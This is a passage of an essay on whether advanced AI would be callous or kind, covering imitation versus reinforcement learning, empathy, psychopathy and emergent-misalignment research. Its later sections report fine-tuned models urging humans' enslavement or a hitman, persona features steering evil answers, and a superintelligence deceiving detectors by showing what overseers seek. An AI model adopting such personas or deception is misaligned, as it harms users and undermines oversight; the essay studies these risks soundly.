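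His claim that there are only two routes to great ability is less secure. When a reader asked how he knew, he mentioned conventional programming as another route but doubted that it could lead to superintelligence. He added that he would probably have heard of any other promising approach, which is a reason to doubt that a third route exists but doesn't prove that none does.

Critics also argue that combining the two routes might produce a different kind of AI, one that acquires a decent character by imitating people and keeps it while learning from reward. Good scientists and entrepreneurs, for example, pursue ambitious goals for decades, and many of them would still refuse to poison a rival. One reader thought such an AI was more likely than not, at least below superintelligence.

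### How far imitation can go

Imitators can do better than the people they imitate. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network to copy chess players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at a level of about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so a network that picks the most popular move avoids many of them. This makes the network better than the players it copied, but it still doesn't find moves that none of them would consider.

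Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky gives the example of a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The author only had to multiply the primes. To predict the page perfectly, a network has to find the primes from their product, which is far more difficult. Learning to predict human writing could therefore require abilities that the writers lacked. Byrnes rejects this argument.

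The mathematical results of 2026 are a better test than either example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents proved that it can. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents took 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form a computer could check. If imitation means repeating what people have already worked out, imitation alone didn't produce the proof.

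### Imitation, reinforcement or both

OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how it trained the model. Current models generally go through both pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Evidence from other models suggests that both stages matter a lot.

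*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference in capability between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, to reinforcement learning. It reports that the two were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but that GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general capability and o3 scored 149. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares models that anyone can download. Among those with equally good pretraining, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the most capable downloadable models (margin of error 35% to 75%). Roughly half of the progress in downloadable models therefore came from something other than better prediction, though Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

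Pretraining has improved quickly too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the prediction errors of OpenAI's models have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. An outside observer guesses in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that the Navier–Stokes model was one of these improved predictors. OpenAI's chief scientist says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

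Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computing power per answer and written-out reasoning within the same few months. Progress sped up on three of the paper's four measures at about that time. Any of these changes could have helped, so it is hard to separate their contributions.

Reinforcement learning might make a model reliably produce ideas that it would otherwise produce only occasionally, or it might create abilities that pretraining never gave it. Suppose a pretrained model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a key idea on each attempt. Ten thousand independent attempts would almost certainly find it, since the chance that they all fail is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. In that case, reinforcement learning would save time but would not be the source of the idea. If the chance were 1 in 10^100, no realistic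 number of attempts would be enough. Byrnes cites several papers that support the first possibility and says that examples of the second might make him reconsider.

The Navier–Stokes proof therefore challenges Byrnes's argument but does not settle it. If imitation supplied most of the ability, then imitation can achieve more than he expected. If reinforcement learning did, developers are already giving language models some of the power of search, and people can observe whether the models become ruthless as a result. The proof itself is little evidence of how such models behave, because an AI can search ruthlessly for a proof without hurting anybody, and Byrnes is happy for ruthless programs to play chess or design computer chips.

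### A sealed box

Byrnes proposes a much harder test, in which millions of language models would spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box with a simulated world. They would pass if they invented anything comparable to the science and technology that humans have created since 30,000 BC. Humans did this without outside help, but he thinks language models as we know them could not.

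The Navier–Stokes agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and mathematicians had been constructing related breakdowns for several years. OpenAI's researchers also moved agents from other problems to this one, gave them an earlier result about a simpler set of equations and passed useful ideas between groups. One researcher told The New York Times that their role was "like a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". Similarly, when Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude had found a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis, it described the work as extending mathematicians' earlier ideas.

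One reader suggested that people who could remember only the past hour might still invent almost anything if they took careful notes. Byrnes replied that linear algebra has dozens of interlocking concepts, and that if a newcomer took over every hour, nobody would have time to get used to the existing concepts and add another. The Navier–Stokes agents are some evidence against his pessimism about notes, since they sent one another 2.7 million messages as they worked. But their training had already taught them the basic concepts of the field.

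Byrnes thinks that to pass the test, the models would have to learn continually and decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right to them, mistakes would pile up, so they would need a reliable measure of success. After centuries of learning from that measure, they would care about doing well on it and little else. Their original training on human text would be a tiny share of what had shaped them. It would be 1%, for example, if they had learned from 99 times as much new material.

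The share doesn't have to shrink, even over a thousand years, if developers or the AI itself keep adding material that teaches good character, for example as 5% of every new batch. One of Byrnes's critics proposes something like this, and adds that people also interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have. But 5% may not be enough if the other 95% rewards cheating. Byrnes also worries that training an AI to look good teaches it to avoid getting caught.

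He has said he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company trained an AI entirely by reinforcement learning, with no human text, and it wasn't ruthless. He would probably also feel confused if reinforcement learning changed a language model so much that its reasoning no longer resembled any human language, and it still wasn't ruthless. He doesn't treat the good behaviour of today's language models as evidence against his view, because imitation still shapes them so strongly.

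### Empathy as a mistake in learning

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge argues that an AI could develop affective empathy even if nobody designed it to. An animal feels rewards, such as the taste of food, and punishments, such as pain, but it must also plan for situations it has never been in. It therefore learns to estimate how rewarding a new situation would be from its similarity to familiar ones. Millidge calls the part of the brain that does this a reward model.

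Being hurt and watching someone else get hurt are similar in some ways. A brain could store them as unrelated events, but it would then need two versions of every concept, one for itself and one for others, and more experience to learn both. If it stores the two events in overlapping form, its dislike of its own pain should extend to other people's.

Suppose an animal's reward model has two inputs, whether *someone* is in pain and whether *I* am in pain, and predicts reward by adding up a number for each one that is true. Both numbers start at zero. When the animal gets hurt, both inputs are true and the reward is −10. Ordinary gradient descent changes the two numbers equally, so each becomes −5. When the animal later sees a companion in pain, only the first input is true, so the model predicts −5, and the animal dislikes its companion's pain even though it has learned only from its own.

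Millidge thinks this explains why empathy is widespread among mammals and why people empathize more with those who resemble them. He contrasts mammals with AIXI, a theoretical agent that can look up the exact value of any situation. AIXI never has to guess from similarity, so it could predict people perfectly and feel nothing for them.

Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that further learning would correct the mistake. A child who loves tofu may be pleased to see feta for the first time because the two look alike, but after one bite, the child will judge feta by its own taste. Similarly, a man who enjoys tofu gets no taste or nourishment when his friend eats some, so his brain should learn to treat seeing his friend eat tofu differently from eating it himself.

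In the example with two numbers, the model predicts −5 whenever the animal sees a companion in pain, but the animal itself feels no pain. Learning will reduce the error until the predictions are right:

| | "Someone is in pain" | "I am in pain" | Prediction for own pain | Prediction for a companion's pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After its own pain only | −5 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| After watching companions too | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

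This is a strong reply, but it makes human empathy puzzling, because adults still wince after seeing other people get hurt many times. Byrnes concludes that evolution must have added something that protects empathy from correction. Millidge partly agrees, but points out that people do become less sensitive to suffering they see often. He suggests that the brain turns the spillover into lasting feelings by rewarding it in some circumstances. He accepts that strong training would probably remove the spillover from an AI, and now presents it as a starting point that developers could strengthen, not as something that would make an AI safe.

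A milder version of the reply applies only when empathy affects what an AI does. One reader noted that flinching at another's pain doesn't reduce an AI's reward, so learning might not remove the flinch. But changing a plan to avoid the flinch does lose reward, as it did for the rats that gave up a sugar pellet to spare a neighbour a shock. An AI trained hard enough to maximize its reward would stop changing its plans for this reason.

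Training can only correct mistakes that come up, though. An AI that learned only from software tasks might never see a person in pain, so its training would neither remove empathy nor create it. Empathy can arise through spillover only if the AI already has feelings that could extend to others, and this AI would have learned only that passing tests is good. The closest it could come to empathy might be liking it when other people's programs pass their tests.

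### Whether full understanding would make an AI kind

The philosopher David Pearce thinks a true superintelligence could not be cruel. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, he considers the objection that some sociopaths do well on intelligence tests and know that their victims suffer. He replies that these sociopaths know it only in the way that someone blind from birth may know that ripe tomatoes are red. They don't fully understand the suffering because they don't experience it.

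Pearce compares full understanding to mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else being touched feel a touch on their own bodies. Someone who felt every injury they caused could not hurt people for fun. On this view, caring only about one's own pain is a kind of ignorance. Another person's pain is just as real and feels just as bad, but people overlook this because natural selection favoured ancestors who acted as though they were the centre of the world. A mind without that illusion would see no reason to treat its own pain as special.

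Real mirror-touch synaesthesia gives this only weak support. In 2007, Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward found that ten people with the condition scored higher than others on emotional empathy, but in 2016 Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues found no such difference in a larger group. Feeling a touch also isn't the same as feeling pain, and neither study tested how people treat each other.

A greater difficulty is that sharing a feeling doesn't determine what someone will do about it. The woman on the train shared a stranger's misery and moved to another carriage. A superintelligence that felt all the pain in the world would have a strong motive to end it, and could do so by painlessly killing everyone who could suffer. Pearce suggests that a benevolent superintelligence might turn a person's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel", and doubts that it would want humans around in their present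 form.

Some people who can feel what others feel also seem to understand others without caring about them. The psychopathic offenders in Meffert's study seemed able to share feelings when asked to. Pearce could reply that their understanding was still incomplete. But if he counts every failure to care as a failure to understand, he has made benevolence part of what he means by understanding, and no example could count against him.

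His claim would then have little bearing on the AI that people are likely to build. Pearce himself thinks an unconscious machine running on an ordinary computer could fill the universe with suffering without knowing what it was doing. Such a machine would lack full understanding by his standard, but it could still predict people well enough to overpower them. In a comment on the essay, G Gordon Worley III adds that Pearce's argument assumes an AI would understand others with the same machinery it uses to understand itself, as humans may do. Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't have to do this.

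### Kindness among many AIs

Natural selection made humans kind partly because kindness attracted allies, and something similar could happen to AI systems that learn by dealing with each other and with people. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argued that people who only pretend to care about their friends usually do badly in the long run, because others notice and keeping up the pretence takes effort. Pretending would be even harder for an AI whose developers could inspect its internal workings and test it in thousands of invented situations.

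How much this helps depends on what a traitor could gain. Let *V* be the value of a partnership, *g* the extra amount an agent could get by betraying its partner, and *d* the chance that others see through a ruthless agent beforehand and refuse to deal with it. A sincere agent gets *V*. A ruthless one gets *V* + *g* if nobody sees through it and nothing otherwise, so on average it gets (1 − *d*)(*V* + *g*). Sincerity pays better when:

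*d* > *g* / (*V* + *g*)

If the partnership is worth 100 and betrayal would add 5, a 5% chance of detection makes sincerity the better policy. If betrayal would add 900, because the agent could take over everything its partners own, the chance of detection has to be above 90%. Training among many agents is therefore most likely to favour sincerity when no agent is much more powerful than the rest.

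Byrnes doubts that the chance of detection would stay high, because a superintelligence could work out what people are looking for and show them that. He thinks most people find pretending tiring because they dislike lying, not because pretending is difficult. Actors and viewers keep track of a fictional story and the real world at the same time without much trouble. If detection fails, a ruthless agent can act like a kind one for as long as that benefits it, and then stop.

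He also distinguishes useful cooperation from kindness. People repair their pocket calculators without becoming fond of them, and craft brewers keep their yeast warm and well fed because they want beer. An AI trained among other agents might similarly learn what those agents want and provide it whenever this brings a reward. To be kind, it would have to want them to do well even when it gained nothing.

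Byrnes illustrates the difference with Alice, a retired hospice nurse who is snowed in with her dying daughter. Nobody else will arrive in time or ever know what Alice does. She could comfort her daughter or wash the dishes. Byrnes expects more than nine in ten people in her place to offer comfort. An agent that had learned to cooperate only because it benefited from doing so would have no reason to comfort the daughter, since she can never return the favour.

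Evolution could produce people like Alice because it shaped what humans find rewarding. AI developers usually write the reward function themselves, so competition among agents changes how an AI pursues its rewards but not what it is rewarded for. Developers could instead let many AI systems compete and copy the reward functions of the most successful, which would be closer to natural selection. Byrnes thinks this is possible but unlikely, because it would take a huge amount of computing power and programmers can already write reward functions that work.

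The distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because a learning system can come to value things outside its reward function. An AI rewarded for successful partnerships might learn to want its partners to do well, or it might learn to want their trust only for its own benefit. Both motives would earn the same reward as long as betrayal never increased the reward during training.

Even AI systems that develop real kindness might not extend it to humans. If they learn to care about the partners they depend on, they may care about one another and not about people, who will have less to offer as machines take over their work. However, human kindness has spread beyond the relatives and allies it evolved to benefit, and some people now leave money to animal charities such as donkey sanctuaries.

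## Whether a mind without empathy is defective

To show that a lack of empathy is a defect, one has to show that the empathy was supposed to be there, because lacking something is not always a defect. Humans have no gills, for example, and nothing is wrong with them. Someone who feels nothing for anybody does seem to have something wrong with them, while someone who feels nothing for donkeys seems merely unsentimental.

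### Disorder as harmful dysfunction

In 1992, the American scholar Jerome Wakefield proposed a test for mental disorders that has been very influential. Jurjako (2018), in *Is psychopathy a harmful dysfunction?*, explains that a condition must meet two requirements:

- Some mechanism in the person fails to do what natural selection favoured it for.
- The failure harms the person, by the standards of their culture.

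The function of a heart is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive. The thumping is a side effect, so a silent heart that pumped well would be healthy.

If an illness must involve a failed mechanism, a society cannot call something an illness just because it dislikes it. In 1851, the physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania. Slaveholders considered running away very harmful, but it was not a disease by this standard because no mechanism in the runaways had failed.

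Many philosophers doubt that Wakefield's test works, and *Defining Mental Disorder* collects their criticisms with his replies. Lilienfeld and Marino (1995), in *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept*, object that many mental abilities are by-products rather than adaptations. If Millidge is right that empathy began as a mistake in learning, someone whose brain corrected the mistake would have no empathy, even though no mechanism had failed. But if Byrnes is right that evolution added a mechanism to protect empathy from correction, that mechanism could fail.

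### Whether psychopaths are disordered

Psychopathy seems to meet the harm requirement. Many psychopaths spend years in prison and have few lasting relationships, though they rarely feel distressed by their condition or ask for help with it.

It is hard to say whether anything in psychopaths has failed. The amygdala, a brain region that helps people learn from fear, often responds less in psychopaths. A frightened face normally makes an attacker hold back, so a weak response could explain some of psychopaths' violence. But Jurjako cites experiments in which the amygdala responded normally when the task directed psychopaths' attention to the threat. The amygdala therefore seems able to work in psychopaths, but under fewer conditions.

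Mealey (1995), in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy*, suggests that a sociopath's mind is not defective. "Sociopath" is another word for psychopath, though some authors distinguish the two. Mealey starts from the idea that guilt and affection evolved because they make people reliable partners. Once most people are reliable, a few can do well by faking these feelings and cheating. If cheats become common, everyone grows suspicious and cheating stops working.

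Suppose honest people have 3 surviving children on average and cheats have 4 − 50*p*, where *p* is the share of cheats in the population (these numbers are invented). When 1% of people are cheats, they average 3.5 children and become more common. When 4% are, they average 2 and become rarer. The population settles at 2% cheats, where both groups average 3. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

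In other species, males can differ in how they reproduce without one kind being defective. Large male bluegill sunfish guard nests, for example, while small "sneaker" males dart in and fertilize some of the eggs.

Mealey thinks there are two kinds of sociopath. Primary sociopaths lack social emotions mainly for genetic reasons, and she expects every culture to have a small, fairly constant share of them. Secondary sociopaths have a milder genetic tendency and turn to cheating after a harsh upbringing, so she expects their numbers to vary with social conditions.

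### Evidence for the strategy

Some of the evidence fits the idea that psychopathy evolved as a strategy for cheating. Genes account for roughly half of the differences between people in psychopathic traits, and people with more of these traits cheat more often in laboratory games. One model that Jurjako cites implies that cheats can persist only if they make up less than 2% of the population, and about 1% of people seem to be psychopaths. But psychopathic traits vary continuously, so the 1% figure depends on the cutoff clinicians choose. On the standard 40-point checklist, the cutoff is usually 30 in North America and 25 in Europe.

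Evidence about reproduction is less consistent. Some studies find that people with psychopathic traits have more children than others, and some find fewer. Many studies count sexual partners instead, which is a poor measure of how many children survive. People with psychopathic traits also tend to die earlier, as do their children.

Another problem is that our ancestors lived in small groups, where a cheat would quickly get a bad reputation. Jurjako repeats an account of how Inuit communities dealt with a man who kept lying, stealing and taking other men's wives. They invited him hunting and pushed him off the ice when nobody was looking. Jurjako replies that such a man may have fathered several children before he was killed.

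In *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy*, Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2012) tried to test whether psychopathy is an evolved strategy or a disorder. By Hamilton's rule, an evolved strategy of exploiting people should spare close relatives, whereas a disorder that broke down people's restraint should put relatives at greater risk. In the case files of 289 violent men assessed at a Canadian mental health centre, 41 had attacked a blood relative, and men with higher psychopathy scores were less likely to have done so.

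This is weak evidence for the strategy view. Psychopaths were less likely to be living with relatives, and when the researchers excluded the 49 men who had lived with theirs, the result was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.065). Some of the men also had schizophrenia or another serious condition, and Krupp and colleagues note that mental illness is associated with violence against relatives. If those men mostly had low psychopathy scores, they could have produced the pattern even if no psychopath had avoided harming his relatives.

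The study also looked at only one offence per man. Suppose two men each attack one relative in their lives, but one also attacks a single stranger and the other attacks nine. If a researcher picks one of each man's attacks at random, the chance that the victim is a relative is 50% for the less violent man and 10% for the more violent one, even though both attacked the same number of relatives. *Is psychopathy a disorder or an adaptation?* (Leedom and Hartoonian Almas, 2012) disputes both the finding and the conclusion that psychopathy is not a disorder.

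Big Think's *How psychopathy might be an evolutionary adaptation* describes a study that looked for physical signs of disorder, such as unusual rates of left-handedness, but the results were inconclusive. A reply to Mealey, also titled *The sociobiology of sociopathy* (2004), argues that at least one other hypothesis explains the data equally well.

The philosophers Thomas Nadelhoffer and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong think psychopathy could be a disorder even if it helps people have more children. They argue that an underactive amygdala is malfunctioning if it shortens a person's life. Jurjako answers that natural selection often favors traits that increase reproduction even if they shorten life. Being male is not considered a disorder, even though adolescent boys die at about three times the rate of girls, partly because they take more risks.

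I think Mealey's theory is possible but unproven. Wakefield thought it unlikely, but accepted that if it were true, psychopathy would be "normal (though problematic) variation". A psychopath's lack of empathy would then not be a defect.

### When a machine's lack of empathy is a fault

A pocket calculator does not care whether its owner can afford the bill it adds up. This is not a defect, because nobody built the calculator to care and no process selected it for caring. The same would be true of a superintelligence designed only to prove theorems.

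The makers might still be at fault. LeCun's car without brakes could match its blueprints and still be defective under American product liability law. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, but it can also have a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A court might therefore call a powerful AI defective because its makers left out empathy, if they knew how to include it and nothing else would have made the machine as safe.

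**A machine designed to care** is a simpler case. Suppose a company designs a nursing robot to give weight to its patients' comfort, but a programmer accidentally sets that weight to zero. The robot is defective because it doesn't do what its designers intended, even if the patients never notice.

Whether an artificial mind without empathy is defective depends on what its designers wanted. Crable reports in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a University of Southern California article, that developers have mostly tried to make language models predict human emotions and "perform" suitable sympathy. If that was all they wanted, a model that comforts people convincingly without caring about them is working properly.

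The hardest case is a language model that learns from people, during pretraining, to respond kindly to distress, and then loses that tendency through later training on programming tasks. Whether the model is now defective depends on what determines its function.

If the developers' intentions determine what counts as a defect, a model that loses its kindness is defective only if they wanted it to stay kind. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned language models on questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, which is a readiness to manipulate others. As few as 36 items were enough to change the models' behaviour on unrelated tasks. The aim was to create antisocial models, so these models worked as intended. A company that found the same traits in its customer service assistant would call the assistant defective.

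Wakefield's test depends instead on what selection favoured. Gradient descent differs somewhat from natural selection because it adjusts one network rather than selecting among many that reproduce. But if it can give parts of a network a function, then the parts that pretraining builds have the function of predicting text. A model that no longer comforts its users still performs that function if it can predict the text of a condolence letter.

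Some philosophers hold that only the most recent selection determines a trait's function. Blind cavefish descend from fish that could see, but they aren't ill, because selection stopped maintaining sight once their ancestors were living in the dark. In the same way, if later training rewards a model only for writing working programs, it no longer maintains the model's kindness, and losing that kindness is not a malfunction. The loss would be a malfunction if the latest training had rewarded kindness and a corrupted file had then wiped it out.

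The developers' intentions seem the most natural standard for judging whether a product is defective. But under that standard, a callous model would stop being defective if the company simply decided that it had wanted a callous model.

### Comparing AI with psychopaths

In 2010, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh considered whether robots could be moral if morality depends on emotions. Robots had no feelings then, so at most they could follow rules. He argued that such "psychopathic" robots would be dangerous because they would lack full moral agency. He proposed building robots that learn to appear to have emotions. He thought this was less troubling than it sounds, because people also judge one another by appearances and never observe anyone else's feelings directly.

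Even if emotions matter as much as Coeckelbergh supposed, a robot that always follows rules differs from psychopaths, who usually know the rules and break them when it suits them. The comparison works better when the rules conflict or don't cover a case. A humane person can then still be moved by the people affected, whereas the robot has nothing but its rules to guide it.

Crable writes that AI agents are "by their very nature sociopathic" because they feel nothing for anyone, and that they may be worse than human sociopaths, who at least fear what could happen to them. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) similarly warn in *Science Robotics* that artificial empathy without feeling promotes "sociopathic behaviors".

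These writers are right that a psychopath and a machine can both understand suffering without being moved by it. But only four of the 20 items on the checklist for psychopathy are about emotional coldness. Each item is worth up to 2 points, so a machine that felt nothing would get at most 8 points out of 40 for its coldness. If it were also as glib, boastful, deceitful and manipulative as possible, it would get 16, still well below the threshold of 25 or 30.

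The score isn't a serious diagnosis, since the checklist was made for people. But the other items include much of what makes psychopaths harm others:

- **Boredom and thrill-seeking.** A bored psychopath may start a fight or steal a car for the excitement. A machine waiting for its next instruction need not be bored.
- **Impulsiveness.** Psychopaths often act on a passing urge, while a machine may have no urges that compete with its plans.
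- **Self-interest.** Psychopaths want money, sex and comfort for themselves, often at other people's expense. A machine may want nothing for itself.

A desire for status is also common. People with more psychopathic traits tend to place more value on power and possessions, and a psychopath may humiliate a colleague just to feel superior, which a chess program has no motive to do.

A machine without these motives is less likely to hurt people as an end in itself. It could still do harm, but the "ruthless sociopath" that Byrnes expects would resemble a psychopath only in its methods, not its goals.

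A machine might also be more dangerous than a psychopath because it lacks a psychopath's weaknesses. Jurjako cites an estimate that about 93% of adult male psychopaths in the United States are in prison or jail, or on parole or probation. *What is malevolence?* describes it as somewhat reassuring that callousness tends to go with recklessness, since reckless people are less likely to gain and keep power. An indifferent machine might instead wait twenty years for the right moment.

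### Defective or dangerous

Whether a machine is defective is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. A toy bear that stays silent when it is supposed to comfort a crying child is defective, but it is no threat to anyone. A cruise missile that hits its target is dangerous because it works as intended. If Mealey is right, primary psychopaths are like the missile, dangerous because they do what natural selection shaped them to do.

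Whether a mind without empathy is defective affects how people are punished and treated. Courts tend to treat psychopathy as a reason for a harsher sentence, but if it is a mental disorder, it might be a reason for a milder one. The question also affects what developers look for in machines. A company that only checks whether its AI matches the design will find a nursing robot whose concern for patients was accidentally set to zero, but will miss the danger in one designed without that concern.

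## Malice and care in AI systems trained on human text

Language models complicate both arguments from evolution. They did not evolve, but they learned from text in which people expressed both malice and kindness, and those people may have unintentionally passed on some of each.

A model could also learn to depict malice without becoming malicious, as a crime novelist does. The most important cases are therefore those in which a model produces malicious output without being asked to portray a villain.

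### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

Researchers found the best-known case by accident. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But its answers to questions unrelated to programming also changed.

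The researchers tested this with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humans. It suggested that a user who had had enough of their husband hire a hitman, and it advised a bored user to experiment with old medicines. A second model scored each answer for harm, and the researchers threw out answers that made no sense. GPT-4o gave harmful answers about 20% of the time after the fine-tuning and never before it. The newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time after fine-tuning, while weaker models hardly changed.

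Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it acts against what the people who build or use it intend.

One control experiment used the same insecure programs but changed the request so that the user asked for insecure code, for example for educational purposes. This version had no such effect. If bad code simply damaged the model, it should have done so in both cases. The difference seems to lie in what the examples imply about the assistant, which is being helpful when it provides insecure code on request but deceptive when it secretly gives it to a user who didn't ask for it.

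In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue thousands of number sequences, and then deleted the instruction from the resulting data. The sequences often contained numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911. A model fine-tuned on them gave harmful answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

The effect doesn't depend on the training that turns a pretrained network into an assistant. Betley and colleagues also found it in a network that had only been pretrained before they trained it on insecure code. That network answered everything in code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task. The insecure code seems to bring out something the network learned in pretraining.

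It is less clear that these answers are malicious. They look more like malice than the behaviour of Russell's coffee robot does, since sending a bored user to the medicine cabinet serves no other goal. But someone who wants to harm another person will usually keep trying, and a single reply can't show persistence. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. The fine-tuned GPT-4o also gave acceptable answers about four times out of five, which would be unusual for someone who wished users harm.

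### A villain the model already knew

Researchers at OpenAI looked for an explanation in GPT-4o's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a very large dictionary. Many of these patterns, called features, correspond to something a person can recognize, such as sarcasm.

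Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a dictionary of 2.1 million features. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects, which made it broadly misaligned, and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Then they tested these by steering, which means adding a feature to the activations while the model is writing:

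*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original list of activations, *v* is the feature's direction and *α* is the strength of the push. A positive *α* strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it.

Wang and colleagues named the feature with the largest effect the "toxic persona". In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o produced harmful answers in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

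Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, or personas, and fine-tuning changes how much influence each one has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is a mixture of a careful assistant, who would write a given insecure program with probability 0.01, and a villain, who would write it with probability 0.1. The training penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the mixture's probability of writing the program. If the villain has 1% of the influence, *p* is about 0.011 and the penalty is about 4.5. If the villain has 90%, *p* is 0.091 and the penalty is about 2.4. Gradient descent therefore gives the villain more influence, which also affects the model's answers to questions unrelated to code, such as questions about husbands.

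Two further results fit this account. First, the same effect appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad advice, even though a reward is only a number and contains no example of how a villain talks. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". Second, the damage was easy to undo. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of its harmful answers, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well, so the model had evidently not lost its helpful character.

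A model could in principle have learned to give bad medical advice and nothing worse. Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated in 2026 why this doesn't happen. They managed to produce a narrowly bad model by adding a second term to the penalty:

total penalty = error on the bad medical advice + *λ* × change in answers on other subjects

With a large enough *λ*, the model gave bad advice about medicine and stayed normal elsewhere. So a narrow solution exists, but training doesn't produce it without help. The general solution was more efficient, since it fitted the bad advice better for the same size of change to the network. It was also more stable, since random changes to the network degraded it less. Similarly, a director can more easily tell an actor to "play a villain" than to "play an honest doctor who is treacherous only about medicine".

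### Where the villain comes from

If models learn a villainous persona in pretraining, it should be possible to find the kind of text responsible. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for it using four open-weight models. They first identified features that caused misalignment. Strengthening one of these in Google's Gemma 3 made 62% of its answers harmful, compared with at most 35% after ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice. They then ran a million web documents through the models to see which activated the features most.

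The documents included fan pages about fictional villains, stories of domination, first-person accounts of abuse, and a lot of mocking opinion writing. Much of it was harmless, since describing a wizard's plan to enslave a kingdom, for example, isn't an attempt to corrupt anyone.

However, training on more of the same text didn't make the models worse. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the human-written documents, harmful answers never exceeded 4.6%, and at that point about a third of the answers made no sense. The effect was clearer when they fine-tuned models on questions and answers that another AI had written from the same documents. After this training, 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers were harmful, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random web pages.

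Vetter and colleagues suggest that the model may already represent the villain before fine-tuning, which then attaches the villain to the role of the assistant. A fan page about an evil wizard describes a character, whereas an evil answer to a user's question suggests that the assistant itself is evil. But they couldn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of AI-written prose. They also used a public collection of web pages in place of the models' secret training text, and they didn't test whether removing such pages before pretraining would remove the feature.

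### Evil, or only contrary

Some of what researchers count as misalignment may be closer to bad taste. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025) describes training GPT-4.1 on conversations in which the assistant expressed unpopular preferences in areas such as music and architecture. None of the examples harmed or deceived anyone. The trained model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on the tests that Betley and colleagues used. Training on popular preferences had a notably weaker effect.

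One reader compared this with asking someone to name their favourite band. Someone who names an embarrassing band with a smirk wants a reaction, and might well also say they would invite Hitler to dinner, while someone who looks sheepish probably just likes the band. Another reader asked how to tell an evil model from one that says unpopular things, and suggested testing it on opinions that are unpopular but decent. If a model's answers are mainly meant to provoke, its behaviour is closer to a teenager's than to a sadist's.

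A small amount of training data can also lead a model to adopt the identity of a particular villain. Owain Evans, who supervised the insecure-code research, told the interviewer Qureshi about an experiment in which a model began to identify as Adolf Hitler after training on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a man's favourite composer.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that the idea of an evil persona explains too much. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how similar each of 822 test questions was to the fine-tuning examples. The further a question was from the examples, the less evil the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. Rewriting the examples in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the harmful answers.

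If a villainous persona had taken over the whole model, the model would presumably behave badly everywhere. When Li and colleagues instructed four models to be evil, the correlation with distance averaged −0.08, but it varied widely between models, from −0.66 to 0.69. They also took the "misalignment direction" they had found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. Harmful answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, when they should have fallen if both models contained the same persona.

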